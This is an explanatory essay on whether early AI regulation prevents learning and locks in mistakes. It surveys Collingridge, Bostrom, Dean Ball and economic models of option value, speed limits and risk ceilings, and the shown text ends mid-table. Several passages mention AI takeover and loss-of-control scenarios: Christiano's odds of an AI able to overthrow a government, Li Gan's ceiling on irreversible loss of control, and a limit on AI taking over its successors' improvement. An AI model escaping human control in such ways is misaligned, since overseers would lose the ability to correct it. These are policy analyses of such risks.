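# Regulating a technology before it is understood: whether early rules prevent learning and lock in mistakes

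## The argument and who makes it

Governments can regulate a new technology early, while engineers and officials still know little about what it will do, or wait until its effects show in use. They faced this choice with drugs, chemicals, aviation and genetic engineering. They now face it with artificial intelligence (AI), where legislatures are writing rules for systems that change a good deal from year to year. An early rule here means a binding rule that a government adopts while people still know little about the technology's main risks or uses. Critics often call such rules "premature", which adds the judgement that they came too soon. Understanding a technology means knowing enough to say which harms it causes, how likely they are, and which measures reduce them.

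One objection to early rules is that they get in the way of understanding and then preserve the mistakes that come from lacking it. The objection is a chain of four claims:

1. When legislators write the rule, they know little about the technology.
2. They therefore aim it at the wrong thing, such as a minor risk or a design that engineers soon abandon.
3. The rule also hinders the research, building or use that would have exposed the mistake.
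4. The rule stays in force, either because the evidence against it never appears or because nobody can gather the votes to change it.

Any of these claims can be false while the others hold. A legislature that knows little can still write a sensible rule, for instance by making companies report accidents of every kind. A badly aimed rule may leave laboratories free to work, in which case researchers find the mistake and the open question is whether anyone acts on it. And a legislature may repeal a bad rule within a couple of years, so that the mistake costs something but does not last. Which claim fails makes a difference to the remedy. If rules persist but do not hinder research, the trouble lies in how legislatures amend their laws. If rules hinder research, an exemption for researchers might be enough. The full charge, that early rules lock in ignorance, needs all four claims at once.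 (Lock-in is a state that is costly to leave even after people learn that it was a mistake.)

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he argued, a society can still change its course easily, but nobody can yet show which harms would justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, firms have invested and people have arranged their lives around the technology, so change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission judged that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance that people could do something about, but the larger effects of mass car ownership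 were not yet visible enough for anyone to legislate against them.

Critics of early rules tend to cite the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and advocates the second. The dilemma as a whole does not support waiting as a general policy, because waiting can leave a society with a harmful technology that has become too hard to change. Collingridge worried mainly about lock-in of the technology, whereas the four-step argument concerns lock-in of the rule, and both can happen in the same field.

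Collingridge's remedy was to assume that decisions about technology will often turn out wrong and to keep them correctable, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A decision is correctable, or "corrigible" in his vocabulary, when people can quickly find out that it was a mistake and easily reverse it. He also advised keeping alternatives available and preferring options whose failure would do little damage. He had technologies mainly in mind, but the test works for laws too. An early rule is much less risky if officials can check it and easily undo it.

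### What Nick Bostrom has said

Critics of early AI rules often cite Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, but his claims are narrower than the ones people cite him to support.

Bostrom's earliest relevant remarks are from a February 2018 talk at the World Government Summit in Dubai. According to a heading in TradeArabia's *Future of superintelligence far from clear* (2018), it was too early for governments to attempt to regulate superintelligence, meaning AI radically smarter than the human brain. Bostrom's quoted words are milder: "still too early really for governments to get involved in a big way." In the same talk he said that governments could help by funding more foundational research, and he saw a near-term role for them in disputes over the privacy of medical data and in regulating driverless cars.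 So he advised against large-scale government involvement in a technology that did not exist yet, but accepted rules for the applications that were arriving. He added that humanity might get only one chance to handle superintelligence correctly, which gives little support to delaying preparation.

By 2023 Bostrom had a second worry, that public alarm about AI might overshoot and end in something like a permanent ban. He described it in an interview with the British outlet UnHerd, which the LessWrong post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes at length, and compared public opinion to a wrecking ball that nobody can control finely. He also said he regretted having focused on risk, and one widely shared summary presented his remarks as a recantation. But he said in the same interview that people should be slightly more concerned than they were, and that a permanent ban remained unlikely. Rob Bensinger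 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, replied that the danger of overshooting was real but far smaller than the danger of doing too little.

The fullest source is Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Most of it is a mathematical model of how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, given that waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Towards the end, Bostrom sets the model aside and lists fourteen ways in which an AI pause (a temporary stop to developing or deploying AI), or a campaign for one, could backfire. Four of them relate to the argument about early rules.

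The first item on the list is a pause that comes too early. People conclude that it was pointless and are less willing to pause later, when a pause would have been useful. This is nearly the reverse of the problem of rules that persist, because here the early measure lapses.

Bostrom also lists badly designed or incomplete regulation, which produces what he calls "safety theater". Such rules add cost and bureaucracy and slow useful applications while leaving the real risks in place. Companies put their effort into compliance instead of reducing those risks. Here he comes close to the claims that early rules aim at the wrong thing and displace better work, though he blames the poor design on the push for a pause and says little about ignorance itself.

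Bostrom also fears that a short moratorium could become a de facto permanent ban. He suggests that because people give much more weight to imminent downsides than to distant ones, decision-makers could reach each launch date, decide against launching that day, and set another. He thinks competition among developers would probably prevent endless postponement, so the danger is greater where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. He also thinks a moratorium that officials adopt on technical grounds is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a popular movement against AI.

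The argument most relevant to learning is part of a point about hardware. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress may be explosive once the pause ends, and people will not have had the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

Bostrom lists ways that pauses, and the agitation for them, could backfire, but he does not argue that early rules in general lock in ignorance. He calls the ways of backfiring "many and quite plausible" without putting probabilities on them, and he also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research. He says twice that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He does tentatively suggest moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. That is a case for a late pause and has little bearing on other rules, such as a reporting law.

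### Dean Ball's version

Dean Ball comes closest to making the whole argument. He is an American policy analyst and was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He set out the argument in September 2025, shortly after leaving the White House, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours. He put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent, and he worries that AI companies could become powerful enough to upset the political order.

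His central claim is that "regulation invites path dependency," meaning that early choices narrow later ones. His example is open-source AI, models that developers release for anyone to run and modify. Wide access to such models might keep a few companies from gathering too much power, and regulation might damage it. He admits that he could be wrong and that open source might turn out to be terrible, and he treats this uncertainty as a reason for caution. He says nobody knows yet whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities selling a commodity or something more like Standard Oil. He doesn't object to small steps, but he thinks a government that takes ambitious ones before finding out may lock in the outcome it wanted to avoid.

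Many researchers expect AI systems that learn new skills on the job. Engineers might give a model an enormous working memory, which would not change the governance problem much, or they might build a model that continually rewrites its own parameters as it works, which would bring different risks. A legislator who writes detailed rules now has to guess which approach will be used. Ball would bet his own money on such a guess, but he wants more than 60 or 70 per cent confidence before he recommends a policy that binds everyone.

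He also expects that once a government creates an office to oversee AI developers, teachers, therapists, actors and other groups whose jobs are under threat will try to use its powers to protect themselves. He cites US workplace-safety rules as an example of old rules obstructing new technology. By his account, they require a person to carry out inspections that drones could do. The example shows rules outliving their circumstances, but these are not early rules in the sense discussed here, since nobody wrote them to govern drones or AI.

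The weakest part of the 2025 version is the claim that rules hinder discovery. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin says Ball thinks premature regulation could lock in the wrong problems, tools and institutions, among other things, and adds that it would make later solutions harder to build. Losing a solution is a serious harm, but it differs from losing the evidence that would show the rule to be mistaken.

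Ball makes exceptions where the threat is well defined. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that quantum computers could break existing encryption, so he approves of the US government setting new encryption standards in advance. He puts biosecurity and cyberdefence in roughly the same class, with somewhat less certainty.

Ball has also changed his mind about particular laws in response to new evidence. In 2024 he opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. He thought its liability provisions were premature, and he disliked its compute threshold, a cut-off for which models the law covers based on the amount of computation used to train them (here 10^26 operations). About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, and Ball concluded that dangerous capabilities were closer than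 he had thought. In 2025 he supported the successor bill, SB 53, though he still objected to its compute threshold. He told Wiblin that little was lost by the delay, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is a fair point, but it covers only the period up to September 2025 and leaves out what officials might have learned from a year of running the earlier law.

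Much of Ball's objection is to what is regulated, more than to when. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that laws cover large AI developers as organisations rather than single out particular models or uses.

### Ball in 2026

Ball's position in 2026 is recognisably the same, but he now emphasises secrecy and official discretion rather than timing. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary testing programme for the most capable models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the programme worked in practice as compulsory licensing. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and it appeared to have asked OpenAI to limit GPT 5.6 to a small set of US companies. Ball wrote that nobody, including the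 administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

He went further in a podcast interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. By the host's account, he was more alarmed that the details of the testing programme would be classified and that intelligence agencies would run it. Ball argued that a society learns to handle each new level of capability through very many people grappling with it at once, and that a small circle of officials has less context and makes brittle policy. This argument fills in much of what the 2025 version lacked by describing how a restriction could stop people from learning. But it applies to secret testing and restricted release, not to rules in general. In the same interview he welcomed the transparency provisions in SB 53 and in similar laws in New York and Illinois. He was also interested in ways competition authorities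 could tolerate narrow coordination among AI companies on a slowdown.

Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that Ball would lead a new policy team at OpenAI. He says he can still write independently, and his main arguments predate the job, but he now works for a company subject to these rules. His latest public statement hardly touches on when to regulate. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience in October to reject the industry's assumption that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society.

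### The opposing positions

Ball's opponents mostly agree that understanding is poor, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. Wiblin put the moderate case to him in the 80,000 Hours interview. A government that waits until the risk is plain may have no time left to build the institutions it needs, while a rule that starts early gives officials time to see how it works and improve it. Clarity may also never come in a field that keeps changing. Others want to slow the technology itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect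 their models and research secrets from theft. Christiano, who was speaking for himself, put the chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nothing slows down. The physicist Max Tegmark goes furthest. In a debate with Ball that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he argued for banning superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. He thinks ignorance justifies the ban, and that the burden of ending it falls on those who want to build.

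### Disclosure duties, standards, licences and bans

These people are often talking about different kinds of rule, and the four-step argument is much stronger against some kinds than against others.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report something, such as its safety procedures, test results or accidents. Legislators can write one without knowing much about the technology, and it forbids no research. It may even produce the missing knowledge. The argument against early rules is therefore weakest here, which helps explain how Ball can be a critic of early regulation and still support SB 53. The argument still applies in part, because legislators must decide who has to report, and a poor cut-off means the wrong companies do.

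Safety standards take more knowledge to write. A standard requires a product or developer to reach a set level of safety or follow set practices, so whoever writes it must know which practices reduce harm. Bostrom considers a rule that would allow advanced AI only once it had met safety standards. He thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that officials would struggle to specify sensible criteria precisely enough. His worry about safety theatre applies most to badly chosen standards, because a company can comply with them fully and be no safer.

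Under a licensing system, nobody may train or release a model without permission. The official who grants permission needs a test for deciding when to grant it. If no good test exists, the official either refuses or decides case by case on grounds that applicants cannot predict, which was Ball's complaint about the 2026 testing programme. Refusal also limits learning, because outside researchers cannot study a model that is never released. But a licensing office can demand evidence before release that a developer would otherwise have no reason to produce. How much others learn then depends largely on whether the office publishes what it finds.

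A ban is easy to write without understanding a technology, because it requires only a definition of what is forbidden, not criteria for safe practice. But it stops more than any other kind of rule, including whatever people would have learned from building and using the technology. How much learning is lost depends on the ban's scope. Illinois and Nevada, as Ball described their laws to 80,000 Hours, bar chatbots from providing mental health services, but other states can still gather evidence. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave no place for such a comparison.

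Proposals often combine several kinds of rule. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the legislative principles that Amodei put forward in a second essay. They include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the improvement of their successors. Someone persuaded by the four-step argument could consistently accept the risk assessments and reject the speed limit.

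How a rule ends matters as much as its type. A moratorium with a fixed end date lapses unless someone renews it, while Tegmark's ban would end only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe to build. That condition is demanding but possible to meet if they can reach agreement through theory and experiments on weaker systems. But if the decisive evidence can come only from systems close to the forbidden ones, the ban would prevent scientists from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

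## Learning by use and learning by waiting

Much of the argument about early rules depends on how people learn about a technology, and economists distinguish two ways. In learning by doing, people learn by building the technology, scaling it up or using it. For example, a side effect that affects one patient in fifty thousand will usually appear only after many people have taken the drug. In learning by waiting, knowledge builds up as time passes and research continues, whether or not anyone scales the technology up. Toxicologists, for example, can learn a lot about a chemical before anyone sells it.

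A rule that holds back use of a technology prevents a lot of learning if people learn mainly by using it, and perhaps very little if they learn by waiting. Several recent economic models of AI policy differ mainly on this point, so they lead to quite different advice.

### Option value

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam this year, or wait to decide until next year, when it will know more about the wildlife there. Waiting still lets it build the dam, but if it floods the valley now, it can't use what it learns later, because nobody can restore what was there. The value of keeping a choice open until people know more is called option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in a 1974 paper on preserving natural areas, which showed that option value should make a government more hesitant to take irreversible actions, even if it is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry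 independently reached the same result that year, finding that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

The argument for delay holds only if the government expects to learn something by waiting and can act on what it learns. Otherwise, delay has no option value and only postpones the benefits.

This reasoning, usually applied to technologies, also works for laws. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei, 2004) treats a new law as an investment. The legislature spends resources on making the law now and hopes for benefits later. It cannot recover those resources if the law fails or circumstances make it obsolete, and it could usually have waited. But while it waits, the public goes without the law's benefits. In an extension, the legislature can learn by doing, from putting the law into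 effect.

The irreversibility in their argument is weaker than lock-in. A legislature that promptly repeals a failed law still can't recover the effort of writing it. Dean Ball and other critics of early AI rules fear lock-in, where the failed law is never repealed.

Option value therefore favours delaying both an irreversible technology and an irreversible rule. A government can seldom delay both, because it generally has to pass a rule to stop a technology from spreading. Anyone who uses option value to argue for delaying one has to explain why the other would be easier to undo.

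Lawmakers also have an option between acting now and waiting, which is to write a vaguer law. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) treats imprecision as a form of flexibility and finds that the more precise a rule is, the more a lawmaker gains by waiting before enacting it. This suggests waiting longer to enact a detailed technical standard for AI models than a general duty to take care. But a vague law leaves courts and officials to decide what it means, and companies may not know what it requires of them.

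The timing of a law also affects what citizens do. Fagan and Khan study a coming crisis that lawmakers and citizens can both take precautions against. They find that when the two kinds of precaution reinforce each other, a government that acts too early or too late can crowd out precautions that citizens would otherwise have taken.

### A two-period example

A small example shows how much depends on the details. People could use a technology in each of two periods. With probability 0.8 it is harmless, and full use brings a gain of 10 a period. With probability 0.2 it is harmful, and full use brings a loss of 30 a period. The average gain from full use is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 a period. Gains in the second period count as much as gains in the first.

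Suppose the technology is in full use from the beginning, and that this shows by the end of the first period whether it is harmful. If people can withdraw the technology, they will keep it if it is harmless and drop it if it is harmful. The first period is worth 2 on average. The second is worth 8, because a harmful technology will no longer be in use and so will contribute 0. The total is 10. If people cannot withdraw the technology, they cannot act on what they have learned, and each period is worth 2, for a total of 4.

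A ban in the first period gives up the initial 2. If research during the ban shows whether the technology is harmless, people use it in the second period only if it is, and the total is 8. If they learn nothing and begin using it anyway, the total is 2.

Finally, suppose people run a trial at one-tenth scale that shows whether the technology is harmful, but that they cannot reverse. The first period is worth 0.2. In the second, a harmless technology goes to full scale, which adds 8 on average, while a harmful one stays at one-tenth scale and subtracts 0.6. The total is 7.6.

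| First period | What people learn | Can they withdraw the technology? | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | The truth | Yes | 10 |
| Ban | The truth | Not needed | 8 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale | The truth | No | 7.6 |
| Full use | The truth | No | 4 |
| Ban, then full use | Nothing | Makes no difference | 2 |

The odds and the stakes are the same in every row, but a ban can be worth four times as much in one case as in another, and full use can be better or worse than a ban. These differences depend on whether people learn by using the technology or by waiting, and on what they can undo.

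Research during a ban will rarely resolve all the uncertainty. Suppose that, if the technology is harmful, research has some chance of exposing this during the ban. The ban is then worth 2 plus 6 times that chance, so it is better than irreversible full use if the chance is above one in three.

The ban's value in the table also depends on the ban ending on time. Suppose there is some chance of lock-in, where the ban stays in force even after research has cleared the technology, and society gets nothing. The ban's value then falls from 8 to 8 times the chance that it ends. It is still better than irreversible full use unless lock-in is more likely than not. But a chance of lock-in just above 5 per cent is enough to make it worse than the small trial, the other cautious policy.

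Companies have some control over whether people can withdraw a technology, so this may change over time. Bocconi University's summary of a study on regulatory timing gives the example of firms that integrate their platforms after a merger, which makes it harder for a regulator to separate them later. A regulator who expected the situation in the first row of the table could end up facing the one in the fourth. The case for acting before companies grow is stronger where they can make withdrawal harder.

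### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman give the most developed case for slow adoption. In their model, every sector of an economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses. If it does, they emerge at a random date, in what the paper calls a "disaster". The sectors that have switched then try to go back, but some cannot. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage.

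Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss. A planner calculates that loss by multiplying together the chance that a disaster is coming, the rate at which disasters surface, the chance that the sector will get stuck with the technology, and the value of what it would then lose. As years pass without a disaster, more sectors meet this test, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

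Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with rough figures. They put the initial chance of a disaster at 20 per cent, double a median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms too. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it takes twenty years on average to surface. Half the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it and suffer damages of one to five times their output. On these figures, the chance of disaster falls to about 8 per cent after twenty years without one, and to about 3 per cent after forty. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, every sector should be using the new one after about forty years if it grows by 2.6 per cent, and after almost sixty if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

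Faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a faster-growing technology also does more damage if it goes wrong. When most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. This holds only if the potential damage is large. In a sector that would lose less from misuse than it gains in output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

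All this depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's explicit assumption that society learns about the disaster at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so waiting reduces output but doesn't slow learning. They defend this as a simplification, because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for some dangers, since testers can measure whether a model writes working malware before anyone sells it. The assumption fits less well with their own example of an irreversible harm, in which schools might find it impossible to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. It is hard to see how anyone would discover that without pupils using chatbots. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in closing that early adoption might help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

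The model supports early rules because companies bear only part of the damage they cause and so adopt the technology too soon. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this completely. Where that is impractical, the government can bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the rest free. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind always improves on doing nothing, provided the regulator has some idea of which sectors are dangerous. They think this is a fair assumption and point to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A critic of early rules would answer that a government can draw up such a list without knowing enough to get it right.

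Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the regulator corrects its policy continuously and at no cost. With the slower of the two growth rates, the right tax falls from the first year as people learn, and after forty quiet years it is less than half its starting level. If a legislature enacted the opening rate and never changed it, companies would by then be paying more than twice the right tax. They say that governments should update such policies, but their model includes nothing that could prevent a government from doing so. The model therefore supports early rules that change with the evidence, but it can't be used to decide whether a legislature should pass a rule it may be unable to amend.

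### Gans: learning by doing

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes a different assumption about learning and reaches different advice. His model has two periods, like the example above. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the scale of use, which runs from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). In the alternative, which he calls "lab learning", researchers have a fixed chance of finding the harm even if nobody uses AI.

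Suppose first that people can withdraw the technology. If they learn by using it, the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt it faster. If they learn in the lab, that prospect doesn't change how much they should use it in the first period, because they learn nothing from using it and can always stop later.

If a technology cannot be withdrawn once adopted, an optimist who would adopt it on the present odds should hold back somewhat when there is a prospect of learning more, whether that learning would come from use or from the lab. A pessimist who would refuse it on the present odds may have reason to begin at a limited scale if use is the only way to learn, but not if the learning can happen in the lab.

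An early ban can lock in ignorance when the legislature is pessimistic about a technology. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the legislature believes the chance of harm is 30 per cent. Use now loses 2 a period on average, so a legislature that considers only this average will ban the technology. If only use can teach anything, the legislature will learn nothing during the ban and will have the same reason to ban the technology in every later period. The ban lasts even though nobody lobbies for it and repeal is easy. It is also a mistake by the legislature's own figures. If people can withdraw the technology, full use loses 2 on average in the first period and gains 7 in the second, a total gain of 5. In this example, full use is worth trying for any chance of harm up to 40 per cent, although the first-period average turns negative above 25 per cent.

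If the legislature cannot withdraw, it is right to stay out when it puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent, because on Gans's assumptions about learning it should begin only if that chance is below about 29 per cent.

In *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, Gans recommended more small-scale experiments, to identify harms while people can still limit the damage. His formal model gives this little support, because in it a small trial has only a small chance of finding anything. With the original 20 per cent chance of harm, an irreversible trial at one-tenth scale is worth about 2.7 in his set-up, compared with 7.6 when the trial was certain to reveal the truth. Going straight to full use is worth 4, and the best choice is to start at two-thirds scale, worth about 4.7. Small experiments are worthwhile when they reveal far more than their size would suggest, as a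 well-designed drug trial does, but not when the harm appears only at scale.

Which kind of learning applies depends on the use of AI. Gans thinks laboratory findings carry over well when the process studied is similar outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building codes, but less well when people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI may make it harder for teachers to assess students, and some students may lose motivation. Over a longer period, it may also give students new and more personal ways to learn. A short study would probably detect the early harms and miss the later benefits, so it could make the technology look more harmful than it is. It could also make a social media algorithm look safe if the damage emerges only after the algorithm has changed how people behave.

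Gans leaves out the lock-in of rules. His planner chooses how much people use AI in each period and, when evidence of harm arrives, reduces use at once if the technology allows it. A pause gives up a period's benefits and whatever people would have learned, but it never lasts longer than needed. Gans is more concerned about lock-in of the technology itself. By the time a harm appears, engineers may have developed one design so far that they can no longer switch to a safer one, so he recommends public funding for several designs at once.

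### Speed limits when both kinds of learning matter

People learn about most technologies both by using them and by waiting, and the two can depend on each other. A side effect may appear only after many people have used a technology and enough years have passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can stop but cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear much of the harm or because it would collect an outsized share of the gains.

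Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit rather than a tax, a fixed cap or a complicated combination of the two. The speed limit caps how far the company can scale up between one date and the next. The regulator sets each cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it has learned so far from scaling and from the passage of time. The next cap can be higher after good news and stay the same after bad news. Below the cap, the company does as it likes and pays nothing.

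They prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no other rule gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however strongly it favours risk. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof is showing that a better-informed company cannot leave society worse off under the cap. A company may stay below the cap because it has private bad news or because it wants to keep the option of stopping. Since it worries less about harm than society does, any restraint that is worthwhile for the company is also worthwhile for society.

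The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A regulator may announce a rule and later find it better to drop it, and a company that expects this will plan accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when there is a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the same guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon. The regulator therefore doesn't need a constitution or a treaty to hold it to the rule.

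This second result concerns a regulator who drops a good rule, so it does not answer the worry about lock-in, which is that a regulator will keep a bad one. In the model, the regulator changes the cap as soon as the evidence changes, without having to assemble a majority or face lobbying from companies or professions that want to keep the old limit. The theorems support a cap that officials can and will revise, but they do not cover a speed limit that a legislature writes into a statute as a fixed number.

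Koh and Sanguanmoo are also cautious about applying their result. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. That counts in favour of learning by doing, although nobody can observe what researchers would have learned during the pause. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They add that people can use time to build protections as well as to learn. Bostrom's model of when to develop superintelligence relies on a similar benefit.

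### When the regulator's estimates are wrong

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all assume a regulator who does not know whether the technology is harmful but does know the probability that it is, the size of the possible damage and how evidence will arrive. Their models therefore leave out the second claim in the argument against early rules, that legislators aim at the wrong thing, though a real legislature may prepare for the wrong disaster.

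Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, show how much a wrong estimate of risk can matter. They model a race in which developers who skip safety work move faster but risk a setback. Suppose the race is short and skipping safety work makes a developer one and a half times as fast. If the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent, developers take precautions anyway and a safety rule changes nothing. If it is below 33 per cent, the rule lowers total welfare. The rule helps only between those two levels, where everyone would be better off if all were careful but competition pushes them to skip safety work. A legislature acting early would have to guess which range the risk falls in, and nobody in this model learns anything that would correct the guess.

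### Li Gan: fixing a rule before anyone knows how well safety research works

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that has to commit itself in advance and wants to make two promises about advanced AI. (This is Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, not Joshua Gans.) The first promise is a risk ceiling, which caps the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The second is a deadline, which limits how far development may fall behind its unregulated schedule, because a rival could overtake a developer that waits too long. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

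In Gan's example, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months, for a total of 30. The ceiling on risk is about 4.9 per cent a month for three companies together. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet it, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. On Gan's central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months if the companies devote all their computing power to safety, so the work would take at least 17 months, which fits within the 30. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as that estimate, no rule can meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

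Gan then looks for a policy that works, and finds one in which companies do only safety research for the first 12 months, then follow the development path they would otherwise have taken, a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so following the path takes an eighth of what is available instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the central estimate. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and get no service for the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the central estimate, another version of the policy would reduce the loss to 4.1 per cent. Better evidence before the regulator writes the rule is therefore very valuable.

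These inputs are judgements, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year's lead over a rival come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Gan derived the central estimate of productivity from another of the project's judgements, that outside risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent, and from his own assumption that such assessment is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk does not change the productivity the regulator needs, provided the ceiling comes down in proportion. The required productivity rises a lot, however, if early safety work loses its value as models improve. If half of the knowledge from that work becomes obsolete, the policy fails even at the central estimate.

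Of these economists, Gan comes closest to describing a rule that cannot change, because his regulator must commit before it knows how productive safety research is and can never reconsider. His model therefore gives some idea of how large the effects of a locked-in mistake could be. Suppose the regulator sets the ceiling so that it expects companies to need a 12-month delay to meet it, by slowing development and moving the spare computing power to safety research. If that research is half as productive as expected, the delay becomes 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. A rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power would keep development on a predictable schedule, but the danger would then depend on how productive safety research is. In one version, where companies put at least a quarter of their computing power into safety and very little into new capabilities,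 the chance of catastrophe rises by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because dangerous models are in use for longer.

Gan assumes the commitment and does not explain why a legislature could not revise the rule later. Companies and outside assessors would presumably see within months how quickly safety work was reducing the danger. A regulator that could then reopen the rule would not have to guard from the start against every level of safety-work productivity it could not rule out, and might get the same protection while giving up less.

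## Whether understanding comes late: Bostrom's timing model

Li Gan's regulator has to act without knowing how much each month of safety research will reduce the danger. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence depends on the same unknown. He also assumes that research reduces the danger fastest in the months just after a capable system exists, when people can study the system itself. If he is right, an early slowdown gives researchers extra time when it is least useful. But the important knowledge may come sooner, or only after people can no longer act on it. In either case, there is much less reason to wait until a capable system exists before slowing down.

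### The basic model

Bostrom counts only years of life for people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is between launching today and never launching, launching gives people a longer life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

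People can also wait while safety research continues. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards. The chance that a launch ends in catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt).

Suppose people put off the launch for a short time. The risk at launch is then a little lower, but some people die of ordinary causes during the wait and lose their chance of a much longer life. As the risk falls, there is less of it left to remove, and eventually the deaths outweigh the gain. This happens when the risk reaches (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Solving for the time it takes to get there gives the best delay:

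t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or negative, people do best to launch at once. The table works the formula for a starting risk of 20 per cent. (A fall of 10 per cent a year means that r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.)

| Fall in risk each year | Risk at which launching becomes best | Best delay from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
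| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

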